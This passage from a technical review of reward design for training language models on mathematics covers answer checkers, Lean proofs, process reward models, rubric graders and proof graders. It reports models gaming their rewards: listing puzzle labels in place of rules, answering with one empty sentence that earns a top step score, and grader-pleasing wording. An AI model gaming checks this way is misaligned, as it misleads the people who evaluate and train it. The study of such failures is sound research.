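| Training answers | Problems with expressions as answers | GPQA-Diamond (multiple choice) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
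|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.3 | 18.1 | 12.5 | 10.2 | 13.3 |
| Expressions and other objects | 29.7 | 43.6 | 22.7 | 24.0 | 31.8 |
| Numbers | 27.3 | 43.5 | 27.0 | 23.8 | 31.2 |
| Multiple choice | 25.0 | 29.3 | 17.7 | 19.8 | 25.2 |

Training on multiple-choice questions gave the worst results, even on multiple-choice tests. Aggarwal and colleagues suspect that it rewards working backward from the options at the expense of deriving the answer. The result is the best evidence for dropping such questions, but the explanation is a guess because the researchers compared accuracy and did not examine the reasoning.

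The case for replacing numbers with expressions is much weaker. The averages differ by 0.6 points, and the model trained on numbers did better on AIME 2024. The numerical answers included fractions and decimals, so the experiment doesn't show how a dataset of small integers, like DAPO's, would compare. Expressions also don't guarantee valid reasoning, as the high false-positive share on OlympiadBench showed.

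Expressions also take more computation to check. Before training on the Principia Collection, the average was 13.3 percent. Training with a rule-based checker raised it to only 16.3 percent, and training with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to verify answers lowered it to 9.5 percent. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it reached 31.8 percent. On a dataset of competition problems with mostly numerical answers, the same three checkers all led to results between 28.7 and 30.5 percent.

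Using problems with complex answers therefore means giving up the near-perfect precision of simple rules and relying on a learned judge, the kind of checker that Huang and colleagues saw a model exploit. The reference answers are also less reliable. For each problem, Aggarwal and colleagues stored the answer that at least five of eight GPT-OSS-120B attempts agreed on, so if that model regularly makes the same mistake, the wrong answer is stored as the reference.

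### Several variants of one problem

A lucky guess rarely works twice. Suppose a response has to give one method and apply it to m variants of a problem, such as the same question with different numbers, and earns the reward only if every answer is right. A valid method succeeds on all of them, while a guesser succeeds with probability $g^m$. The false-positive share becomes

$$\frac{(1-v)\,g^m}{v + (1-v)\,g^m}$$

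where v is again the chance of a valid solution. The middle column of the table shows the result for v = 0.01 and g = 0.02. The last column adds an invalid method that happens to work on every variant and accounts for 1 percent of responses.

| Variants | Guessing only | Guessing and a wrong method that always works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 75% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 51% |
| 3 | 0.08% | 50% |

A second variant does more against guessing than almost any change of answer format, but it does nothing against the wrong method. Adding more variants would still leave the share at 50 percent.

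Such methods are easy to find. The false rule that remainders of powers of 7 repeat every five powers gives the right answer for a quarter of all exponents, so it would fail on at least one of three randomly chosen exponents about 98 percent of the time. But a problem writer who likes round numbers might choose 200, 300 and 1,000, and the rule would pass all three because it is right for every multiple of 20.

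Better variants would help in that case, but no variants will help when an unproved assumption is true. A solution that assumes the largest triangle with a given perimeter is equilateral gets the correct area for every perimeter. The pattern for the sums of odd numbers also always holds. Variants test whether a method gives correct answers, and these methods do, even though they lack a proof.

Requiring several correct answers also takes rewards away from valid solutions. If a model has the right method but carries it out correctly only 80 percent of the time, it gets three variants right in 51 percent of attempts. The calculation also holds only if a response uses the same method for every variant. If the model worked on each variant separately and found a valid solution one time in 100, it would validly solve all three one time in a million. Guessing would get all three right about eight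 times in a million, so the requirement would give guesses a larger share of the rewards.

### Lists of labels instead of rules

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) used a kind of variant that is easier to produce to expose a shortcut in logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and says whether each train goes east or west. The model has to write a logical rule that explains the directions. For example, if train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west, a good rule is that a train goes east if it has a red car.

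The checker tests only whether the output gives every train in the puzzle the right direction. Some models therefore skipped the rule and listed each train's direction, writing that train0 goes east and train1 goes west. Others hid the list in something that looked like a rule, for instance that a train goes east if it has car0_1 or any of several other named cars.

Helff and colleagues check the same output again after renaming all trains and cars while keeping their colors and other properties. A rule about red cars still works, but a list that mentions train0 fails because no train has that name anymore. The model answers only once, without access to the renamed puzzle, so the extra check takes almost no compute.

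GPT-5-nano took the shortcut in 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles, while GPT-5 took it in only 4 of the full 1,000. For GPT-5-mini, the count rose from 0 at low reasoning effort to 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Models that, as far as the researchers could tell, had not been trained with RLVR never took it.

The comparison between models does not fully support Helff and colleagues' conclusion that the behavior is specific to models trained with RLVR. GPT-5-nano produced about three quarters of the shortcuts, two of the three OLMo models trained with RLVR produced none, and the OpenAI models are only presumed to have been trained with RLVR.

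Their training experiment is more persuasive. They trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model, changing only the checker. With the original checker, the reward and the score on renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept rising while the score on renamed puzzles leveled off, and by step 500 the two were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the renaming check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

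Strictly speaking, these are checker errors, because the task asks for a rule, not a list of trains. They resemble false positives in that every train's direction is correct but the general reasoning is missing. The remedy has the same weakness as variants in mathematics. If all the eastbound trains happen to have a short car, a rule about short cars passes both checks even when the intended rule was about color, because renaming doesn't change the cars' lengths. Helff and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to mathematics.

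A mathematical counterpart would be to require a general formula and test it on hidden inputs. A memorized number would fail this test, but a correct formula would still pass without a proof.

### Permission to give up

Ren and colleagues tried to prevent shortcuts by changing the prompt. All four of their versions let the model declare that it cannot solve the problem rigorously. One version lists the forbidden shortcuts. Another asks the model to show that its answer is the only possible one. A third explains how the solution will be graded and allows enumeration where a problem calls for it. The strictest requires the model to state its planned derivation in advance and mark each key step as derived or guessed.

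GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 336 hard problems under every version, and the panel of language models from the shortcut audit judged the solutions.

| Instructions | Correct | Correct and unflagged | Gave up | Flagged among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.5% | 34.7% | 0% | 16% |
| List of forbidden shortcuts | 38.3% | 34.8% | 13.2% | 9% |
| Show that the answer is the only one | 37.6% | 34.1% | 16.5% | 9% |
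| Explain the grading | 39.8% | 35.1% | 13.1% | 12% |
| Plan first, mark guesses | 33.3% | 31.3% | 22.5% | 6% |

Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell by 8.2 points, while the rate of correct answers that the panel did not flag fell by 3.4 points. Ren and colleagues infer that much of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts, since models that could derive those answers should still have done so once shortcuts were ruled out. That is broadly right, but the 3.4-point drop is a substantial loss of apparently good solutions. It came mostly from Claude Opus 4.7, whose unflagged correct answers dropped from 41.2 to 33.0 percent, while Gemini's barely changed.

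The simple list of forbidden shortcuts seems to be the better option. It removed about half of the flagged correct answers without reducing the number of unflagged ones. On competition mathematics, some instructions increased the share of unflagged correct answers. Requiring models to show that their answer was the only one raised this share from 51.9 to 56.2 percent, so they could evidently derive some results that they would otherwise have guessed.

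It is harder to tell how much the reasoning improved, because Ren and colleagues built the prompts and the judge from the same expert labels. A model that has just read what counts as a shortcut may write the same guess in more careful language, and their analysis found that the automatic judge sometimes accepts text that only looks like a derivation.

These were instructions to finished models. In training with an ordinary outcome reward, the permission to give up would not last, because giving up earns 0 and a guess earns g on average. Training would need to make wrong answers worse than no answer. If a wrong answer costs c, guessing stops paying when

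$$c > \frac{g}{1-g}$$

A penalty of just over 0.02 is enough to deter a guess that is right 2 percent of the time. For a yes-or-no question, the penalty has to exceed 1, which would also discourage honest work, since a ten-step derivation that succeeds 35 percent of the time is worth attempting only if the penalty is below 0.54. Such penalties therefore make sense only after the builder has removed the easily guessed questions. They would do little about a wrong method that reaches the correct answer 97 percent of the time, because the penalty would have to be above 32.

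### Proofs that a computer can check

Each of these measures still lets some invalid arguments earn the reward. Formal proof is stricter. Lean is a programming language in which a person or a model states a theorem and writes a proof. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems. If training rewards only proofs that the kernel accepts, a guess on its own earns no reward.

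Guessing can still be part of the work. To find every real x with $x^3 + x = 10$, a model may try 2 and see that it fits. But to prove the theorem

$$x^3 + x = 10 \iff x = 2$$

it also has to show that no other number works. Lean would likewise reject the solution to the Olympiad's functional equation that wrote down the right functions without excluding others.

Lean accepts proofs by any method, including an exhaustive search or an argument that the model constructed backward from a remembered answer.

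The kernel's guarantee covers the theorem as someone wrote it in Lean, which may differ from the problem they had in mind. If the translation of the cubic equation states only that some real x satisfies it, then checking that x = 2 works is a complete proof, and it skips the hard half of the problem. If a translation accidentally includes contradictory conditions, any conclusion follows from them, so a model can prove the theorem without doing the intended mathematics.

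Mistakes in a formal statement can also make a true result impossible to prove. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 0 − 1 is 0. The statement that n − 1 + 1 = n for every natural number n is therefore false in Lean. At n = 0, the left side is 1.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, searched for such defects in five widely used Lean benchmarks and their derivatives. Their automatic checks produced 4,833 findings. A program could certify the problem in 398 of them, such as a counterexample to a supposed theorem, conditions that nothing satisfies, or a false axiom. The total does not estimate how many theorems are broken, because the findings vary in kind and one theorem may have several. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also corrected parts of the benchmarks and retested provers on them. Some defects had inflated the provers'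 scores and others had lowered them.

In training, a formal theorem that is easier than the original problem would act like a guessable question. Every accepted proof would be valid, but the model would learn to prove the wrong statement. The kernel cannot detect this mismatch, so a person or another model has to compare the formal statement with the original problem.

Gupta and Joshi describe a training method, JURY-RL, that automates the translation. The model answers each problem several times, and the most common answer is used to assign rewards only if a Lean proof confirms it. The method needs no reference answers, and it requires a proof of only one answer per problem instead of one for every response. It worked about as well as training with reference answers. For one of the three models tested, the average score over nine benchmarks was 35.40 percent with JURY-RL and 35.56 percent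 with reference answers.

Translation is the weak point here too. The method's precision was 84.5 percent, so about 15 of every 100 answers that passed were wrong. That is far more than with the rule-based checkers, which have a reference answer to compare against. A correct kernel doesn't accept invalid proofs, so most of these errors presumably arose in translating the problem and answer into a formal statement.

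JURY-RL does not reduce false positives either. Once Lean has confirmed that $7^{100}$ leaves remainder 1 on division by 5, a response that reaches 1 through the false rule earns the same reward as a valid one, because the proof covers only the answer, not the response's reasoning. A formal proof removes false positives only if it is the model's own solution. If the solution is in ordinary language, a grader has to read it to check the reasoning.

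## Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

To grade reasoning in ordinary language during training, researchers have built models to three main designs.

| Grader | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Process reward model | The problem and a solution divided into steps | A score for each step |
| Rubric grader | The problem, criteria written for that problem, and a whole solution | One score, for example from 0 to 10 |
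| Proof grader | The problem and a complete proof | A written assessment and a verdict |

The idea of rewarding reasoning is older than RLVR. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on steps with feedback on answers for mathematical word problems. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues trained a grader on human labels of individual steps. These labels are expensive because someone has to judge every step instead of one answer, as *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) points out. They also contain mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20 percent of the labels in PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues' dataset, are wrong.

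### Scores for individual steps

A system called Math-Shepherd labels the steps of a solution without human labelers. A model completes the solution several times from the end of each step, and the step's label is the share of completions that reach the correct answer.

This label measures whether a step leads to the correct answer, not whether the step is valid. Suppose one in eight attempts at the $7^{100}$ problem reaches the correct answer, 1. Solutions that state the false rule about powers almost always reach it, so stating the rule raises the estimated chance of success from 0.125 to nearly 1. Rewarding such increases would concentrate credit on the false rule, whereas an outcome reward at least spreads the credit over the whole solution.

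The method also uses a lot of computation. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), Singh, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with rewards of this kind. They cut each solution at five points and sampled four completions from each point. These completions made up 91 percent of the text the model generated. After the same number of updates, the model was 1.5 points more accurate than a copy trained with GRPO on outcome rewards alone. But with the same number of generated tokens, ordinary GRPO made 584 updates instead of 50 and finished 14.3 points ahead. At equal training time it was 7.8 points ahead. Sampling one completion at each cut narrowed that lead to 2.2 points.

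A trained process reward model takes less compute to run because it scores the steps without extra completions. Some of these models, such as Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, estimate the chance of success after each step, so the last score can serve as the score for the whole solution. Others, such as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, identify the first wrong step. For these, researchers usually take the lowest score or multiply the scores. If nine steps score 0.95 and one scores 0.3, the lowest score is 0.3 and the product is about 0.19. The product also penalizes long solutions, since ten steps at 0.95 give only 0.60.

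### How models exploit step scores

DeepSeek-AI avoided neural reward models because of reward hacking, and later experiments support its caution. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems, with a process reward model's score as the only reward.

With the smaller Skywork grader, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never rose above about 4 percent. Tiwari and colleagues reworded the model's solutions to AIME 2025 problems, without changing the mathematics, to find out what the model had learned.

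| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43 percent. Rewording ordinary solutions lowered the score from a larger Skywork grader by only 0.02 on average, so most of this loss probably came from removing a style the model had learned because it scored well. The other 57 percent is not evidence of better reasoning either, because nearly all of the model's answers to the training problems were still wrong.

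With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the grader, the model ended up answering every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This got the maximum score because it contains no mistake, but the model's accuracy fell to zero.

The same grader had withstood a deliberate attack. Tiwari and colleagues searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On new problems, the best string raised the smaller Skywork grader's average score from 0.305 to 0.924, but lowered the Qwen grader's from 0.287 to 0.245. The attack could only add text to an existing solution, whereas the model in training could also leave the solution out. A simpler test gave a better warning. Deleting the question lowered the Qwen grader's score by only 0.07 on average, so the grader was hardly using the question and could not have been checking whether the solution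 answered it.

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, compared the two kinds of reward directly. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on outcome rewards and another on the product of its step scores. The first reached 71.11 percent on GSM8K and the second 31.16 percent. (Gupta and Joshi's survey prints these figures with an arrow between them, but they describe two separately trained models, not one model before and after.)

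The damage was much smaller with seven-billion-parameter models, which scored 92.33 and 92.00 percent. Size may not be the only reason, because Agrawal and colleagues trained these larger models through a low-rank adapter, a small set of added parameters, which may have limited how much the models could change.

Wrong solutions with high step scores tended to be longer than other wrong solutions, with more steps and certain recurring stylistic words. On a set of hard problems, solutions from the model trained on step scores averaged 0.51 with the grader used in training but 0.03 with a second grader, Math-Shepherd. Comparing two graders this way is a simple test for exploitation, provided that they do not share the same weakness.

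*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) tries to correct such biases in the grader and reports a gain of 11.37 points on GSM8K. That gain is in answer accuracy, and the *VeriGate* comparison also judges solutions by their answers. Agrawal and colleagues worry that on harder datasets, many solutions with correct answers get low step scores. Some of those solutions may have reached the correct answer through invalid reasoning, in which case the grader was right to mark them down.

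### A rubric for each problem

A rubric gives the grader a list of what a valid solution to a particular problem must contain. For the $7^{100}$ problem, it might require a proof that the remainders repeat every four powers. The solution with the false rule would then lose points even though its answer is correct.

Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the criteria for *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They target the six types of false positive, for example by requiring a solution to check the conditions for an operation and to justify general claims with more than a few cases. They also cover the overall strategy, the calculations and the conclusion, and must allow any valid method. Yuan and colleagues discarded problems where Gemini's answer differed from the reference answer, leaving about 9,000 of the 10,000.

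They then collected solutions from weaker and stronger models and had Gemini score each one from 0 to 10 against its rubric. After balancing the data so that no range of scores dominated, they trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B-Base to predict Gemini's scores. This copy learned first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, with a reward for coming close to Gemini's score. The grader reads the problem, the rubric and a solution, writes an analysis and gives a whole number from 0 to 10, which is divided by 10 to get the reward.

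Using a small grader reduces the number of calls to Gemini, which has to write only one rubric per problem. Yuan and colleagues estimate that having Gemini grade every step directly would take about 200 calls per problem, for ten solutions of about 20 steps each.

### Rubric rewards against outcome rewards

To test the rubric reward, Yuan and colleagues repeated the training of their outcome-rewarded model and changed only the reward. On AIME 2024, verified Pass@1024 was 26.7 percent with the outcome reward and 62.6 percent with the rubric reward, a difference of about 11 of the contest's 30 problems. The rubric-trained model also had higher ordinary Pass@k on all four benchmarks at every number of attempts, so rewarding rigor did not lead to fewer correct answers.

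The mix of errors changed as well.

| Type of false positive | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Outcome irrelevance (harmless errors) | 67 | 118 |

Yuan and colleagues attribute the increase in harmless errors to more detailed solutions, which leave more room for mistakes. This is plausible, and the change is an improvement if a complete proof with a wrong side calculation replaces a jump to the answer. Their argument that the model was not padding its solutions to get a higher grade is weak. It relies on the finding that longer solutions were less likely to be valid (a correlation of −0.24), but hard problems lead to both longer solutions and more errors, so the correlation could be negative even if padding raised the reward.

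Gemini made the judgments behind these results, and the improvement is smaller when measured by human labels. By those labels, 38 percent of the outcome-trained model's correct answers were false positives (152 of 403), compared with 33 percent of the rubric-trained model's (152 of 456), a difference that could be due to chance. The rubric-trained model produced more correct answers with valid reasoning (304, compared with 251) but the same number of false positives. The annotators also counted harmless errors, so the number of false positives with serious errors may still have fallen.

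Here, as in Wen and colleagues' comparison, a judge's occasional wrong acceptances can inflate verified Pass@k when k is large. Gemini accepted about 3 percent of the false positives in the hand-graded sample. Such errors probably explain only part of the gap, because they would also have helped the outcome-trained model, whose score stayed low.

### What the rubric grader misses

Yuan and colleagues tested how well three small graders could detect false positives. The rubric grader had an F1 score of 0.693. Qwen3-4B scored 0.549 when it received the list of error types but no rubric, and ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, a process reward model, scored 0.381. The researchers chose the best-performing cutoff for the rubric grader and for the process reward model, so those two scores may be slightly inflated.

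Among solutions with a rubric score of 0, 98.2 percent were false positives. Among those with the top score of 10, 17.6 percent still had invalid reasoning. That figure comes from a fixed set of solutions, and it could rise during training, because training rewards any solution that gets a 10, including those with invalid arguments that the grader overlooks. The grader does not change during the run, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it may become less accurate as the model improves.

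Gupta and Joshi describe this happening in medicine. As training with a weak grader continued, the share of newly credited rubric criteria that the responses did not meet rose from 39 to 65 percent. There was no such trend with a stronger grader.

Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores that trained the grader and judged the final solutions. If it consistently misses some kind of error, training can reward that error and the evaluation will not count it. Yuan and colleagues compared Gemini's verdicts with the human labels and found no bias toward the rubric-trained model. But they could not determine how much of the improvement comes from using rubrics and how much from learning from a stronger model. Separating the two would require Gemini to score solutions without rubrics, which they considered too expensive. The method also needs a teacher that can solve the training problems, so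 it cannot easily train a model to surpass the best existing ones.

### Graders for complete proofs

Many mathematical problems ask for a proof and have no short answer to check. Some researchers have converted theorems into questions with checkable answers, but this makes guessing possible again. In *Proof-RM*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an undergraduate with modest competition experience try such questions without working out full proofs. The student got 84 percent of the inequality questions right in at most one minute each, mostly by trying special values, and 70 percent of the prove-or-disprove questions right in at most five minutes each.

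Yang and colleagues therefore trained a model to read a problem and a complete proof, check the argument and return "true" or "false". Training it required many correct and incorrect proofs, and convincing incorrect ones are hard to find. The researchers started from competition problems with known proofs and used language models to create more proofs. The models wrote some from scratch and made others by rewording existing proofs. The researchers also hid key steps of correct proofs and had a model fill them in, which often produced subtle errors in an otherwise polished argument.

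Three language models then judged each proof, five times in all, and Yang and colleagues kept only proofs with a unanimous verdict. People checked samples from each combination of problem source, writing method and model. If they agreed with the verdicts too rarely (less than 90 percent of the time in the last round), the researchers discarded all proofs from that combination. They ended up with 20,904 labeled proofs. They estimated that the process took less than a tenth of the time needed to check every proof by hand.

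Any mistake that all three models make ends up in the labels. Requiring unanimity also removes the most debatable proofs from the training data, but not from the test set.

| Grader | Accuracy on the main test | Accuracy on a separate collection of proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 32-billion-parameter model before this training | 72.5% | 70.2% |
| ProofRM-32B | 82.4% | 81.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 74.5% | 82.7% |

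Even with 82.4 percent accuracy, the grader can accept more invalid proofs than valid ones when most proofs are invalid. Suppose the grader is equally accurate on valid and invalid proofs, and a model proves a theorem validly once in ten attempts. Out of 1,000 attempts, the grader accepts about 82 valid proofs and 158 invalid ones, so about two thirds of the rewarded proofs are invalid. Under the J equation, valid reasoning would still gain on average, but the model may find a type of invalid proof that the grader nearly always accepts.

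Yang and colleagues tested ProofRM by having it choose among finished proofs, and the eight-billion-parameter version matched or beat some leading models. They did not use it to train a proof writer, so the experiment gives little evidence of how reliably ProofRM would grade proofs from a model that is learning to get higher scores from it.

### Graders that are right for the wrong reasons

Training a grader on true-or-false labels creates the same problem as training a model on final answers. With only two verdicts to choose from, a grader can guess correctly half the time, and a correct verdict earns full reward even if the analysis behind it is nonsense.

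Yang and colleagues ran into this during training. The grader sometimes repeated itself, inserted irrelevant text or jumped to a verdict, and when the verdict happened to be right, the reward reinforced the behavior, until training eventually collapsed. They added a second model, DeepSeek-V3.1, to look for these symptoms and withhold the reward when it found them. It flagged between 0.6 and 2 percent of outputs in one stretch of training, and the frequent collapses stopped. But they told this model to ignore the mathematics, so a fluent analysis that rejects a proof because of an error that doesn't exist still earns the reward if the proof is wrong for another reason.

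Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, check the mathematics of the analysis as well. Their grader lists the faults in a proof and then gives it a score s′ of 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). Experts scored a set of proofs for training. At first, the grader's reward depended only on its format and on how close its score came to the expert's score s:

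$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

Shao and colleagues saw that a grader could get full reward for invented faults. They had experts rate the grader's analyses and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to do the same. It reads the problem, the proof and the analysis, and judges whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. The grader's reward then became the product

$$R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

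in which the last factor is the meta-verifier's rating. A correct score with an invented justification now earns little or nothing.

The average quality of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier supplied both the reward and this measurement, so part of the increase may come from analyses that it rates higher but that are no better. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives some reason to worry about this. It studied graders that choose between two responses, and found that they often made the right choice with faulty criticism. Asking another model to judge the criticism was much less accurate than comparing it with criticism written by people. The meta-verifier has the advantage of training on expert ratings, and checking a reported fault is usually easier than finding one.

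### Training a model to assess its own proofs

Shao and colleagues used the grader to train a proof writer. The writer produces a proof and then an assessment of it in the grader's format. If both are in the right format, its reward is

$$0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z$$

where $R_Y$ is the grader's score for the proof. $R_Z$ measures the self-assessment, and is high when the writer's score agrees with the grader's and the reported faults are real. The table gives the reward when the meta-verifier fully approves of the assessment.

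| Grader's score for the proof | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model writing a proof earns more reward for reporting that the proof has failed than for presenting it as correct, but it earns the most for fixing it. This encourages the model to look for faults before it finishes.

As the writer improves, its errors become harder to find. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a grader without reference answers rejected 68 percent of wrong solutions from a weak model but only 17 percent of those from a strong one. Shao and colleagues therefore retrain the grader on the writer's newest proofs. To label each proof, they run the grader on it many times and have several meta-verification runs vote on any faults it reports. A proof gets a low score if the votes confirm enough of the reports,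 and a score of 1 if they confirm none. Unclear cases go to experts or are left out. This procedure entirely replaced human labeling in the last two rounds, and the researchers report that the labels they spot-checked agreed well with expert judgment.

This procedure can fail when the grader never detects an error. A proof containing that error would get the label 1, and the next grader would be trained to accept it.

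Repeated checking does help catch errors that the grader notices only occasionally. For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues had the model refine a pool of proofs until one passed 64 separate checks. If each check independently had only a 10 percent chance of finding a flaw, a flawed proof would pass all 64 about 0.1 percent of the time. Real checks are not fully independent. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading models, used together as judges, provide only about as much information as two independent ones.

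The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Human experts graded the final proofs, so these results do not depend on the model's own grader. A system trained with a learned proof grader can therefore write rigorous proofs at a high level. The grader's contribution is harder to determine because the comparisons are with other companies' models rather than with a copy of this model trained on final answers.

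### Cost, coverage and exploitability

The more of an argument a reward covers, the more it costs and the more it depends on a model's judgment.

| Reward | Main cost | Problems it can cover | Main way to exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | Almost nothing per solution | Those with a short reference answer | Guesses, recalled answers and false methods that work |
| Sampled completions from each step | Many extra completions | The same | False steps that lead to the correct answer |
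| Process reward model | Step labels, then one more model to run | Any solution with clear steps | Favored wording, or text too empty to contain an error |
| Rubric grader | One strong-model call per problem, plus training and running a small grader | Those the strong model can solve | Faults that the rubric omits or the grader misses |
| Proof grader | Expert or model labels, and often many readings of each proof | Proofs as well as answers | Errors that the grader consistently overlooks |

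Proofs in Lean are much harder to exploit than any of these, but someone has to translate each problem correctly.

Researchers have not tested the graders against the same model on the same problems, so the last column shows only the kind of failure to expect. Process reward models have the worst record, partly because several groups have tested them as the only reward. ProofRM may look safer only because nobody has reported testing it that way.

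### Combining the two rewards

An empty sentence can satisfy a learned grader, such as a process reward model, but it fails an answer check because it doesn't contain the correct answer. The grader may also reject a lucky guess that passes the answer check. The simplest way to use both is to multiply their scores, as in the reward from the *PRIME* benchmark.

The table shows when this helps by giving the share of rewarded solutions that have invalid reasoning. The calculation assumes that the grader is right 82.4 percent of the time, like ProofRM-32B, and that it makes the same share of mistakes on valid and invalid solutions, whatever their answers. As before, v is the chance that a solution is valid, and g is the chance that an invalid solution reaches the correct answer.

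| Problem | Answer only | Grader only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (v = 0.5, g = 0.02) | 2% | 18% | 0.4% |
| Hard (v = 0.01, g = 0.02) | 66% | 95% | 30% |
| Nearly always answered correctly (v = 0.7, g = 0.97) | 29% | 8% | 8% |

On the hard problem, the grader alone is worse than the answer check alone because it accepts so many invalid solutions by mistake. Together they cut the invalid share by more than half. On the last problem, where invalid methods almost always reach the correct answer, the answer check adds almost nothing and the result depends on the grader. The real benefit is probably smaller than the table shows, since an invalid solution is likely to be more convincing when its answer is correct. The product also withholds the reward from about 18 percent of valid solutions.

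Adding the two rewards gives less protection than multiplying them. If each counts for half of the sum, an empty sentence that always satisfies the grader earns 0.5 every time, whereas multiplying would give it zero because it has no correct answer. An honest attempt that reaches the correct answer 20 percent of the time and satisfies the grader 40 percent of the time earns 0.3 on average from the sum, so training would favor the empty sentence.

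Adding rewards for reasoning has had mixed results. Agrawal and colleagues added the outcome reward to the score for every step and found no consistent benefit from giving it more weight. Singh and colleagues added rewards from sampled completions to ordinary GRPO. When these rewards had a small weight, accuracy stayed within three points of the result with outcome rewards alone, but with a large weight it was 12.4 points lower. *PRPO* (2026) rescales the step scores within each solution before adding a term for the outcome, and reports higher accuracy than either GRPO or a plain sum of the outcome reward and the average step score. All three studies compare the accuracy of final answers, so none shows whether fewer invalid arguments earned rewards.

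*VeriGate* uses the two rewards at different times. If a group contains both correct and wrong answers, it trains with ordinary GRPO. It uses the step scores only if every answer is wrong. Each token's score depends on how the total for its own step and all later steps compares with the group average.

Agrawal and colleagues report relative gains over GRPO that average about 20 percent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12 percent for the larger one. Average accuracy on the six benchmarks rose by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points, respectively, and most of the smaller model's gain came from the AMC. Without the gate, the smaller model's GSM8K score fell from 72.1 to 67.7 percent. Agrawal and colleagues also prove that the model gains nothing from a trick that raises all the totals in a group equally. But a new trick appears in only some of the responses at first, and those responses still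 gain from it. Adding up positive step scores can also favor solutions with more steps.

This design can help a model get started on problems it cannot yet solve, but it does not address false positives. The step scores never apply to a group that contains a correct answer, so a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning gets the same reward as under ordinary GRPO.

Multiplying the answer check by a second score can also help when the check itself is faulty. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) multiplied the checker's verdict by a second model's estimate of the probability that a person had written the solution. They kept training this second model to tell human solutions from the latest machine-written ones, so that it could detect new tricks. On a number puzzle with a deliberately flawed checker, true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 percent with this combined reward,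 while a model trained on the checker alone learned to exploit the flaw. The method needs human solutions for training, and a solution that resembles them may still be invalid, since people also generalize from a few cases and forget to check conditions.

Multiplying the answer score by the grader's score is most useful against false positives in mathematics when the grader checks validity and the answers are hard to guess. The answer check then removes most of the invalid arguments with little computation, and the grader has to catch only those that reach the correct answer. Yu and colleagues' added rewards could not replace the grader because they do not test validity. Theorems without a short answer have no answer score, so the reward is only as reliable as the grader.
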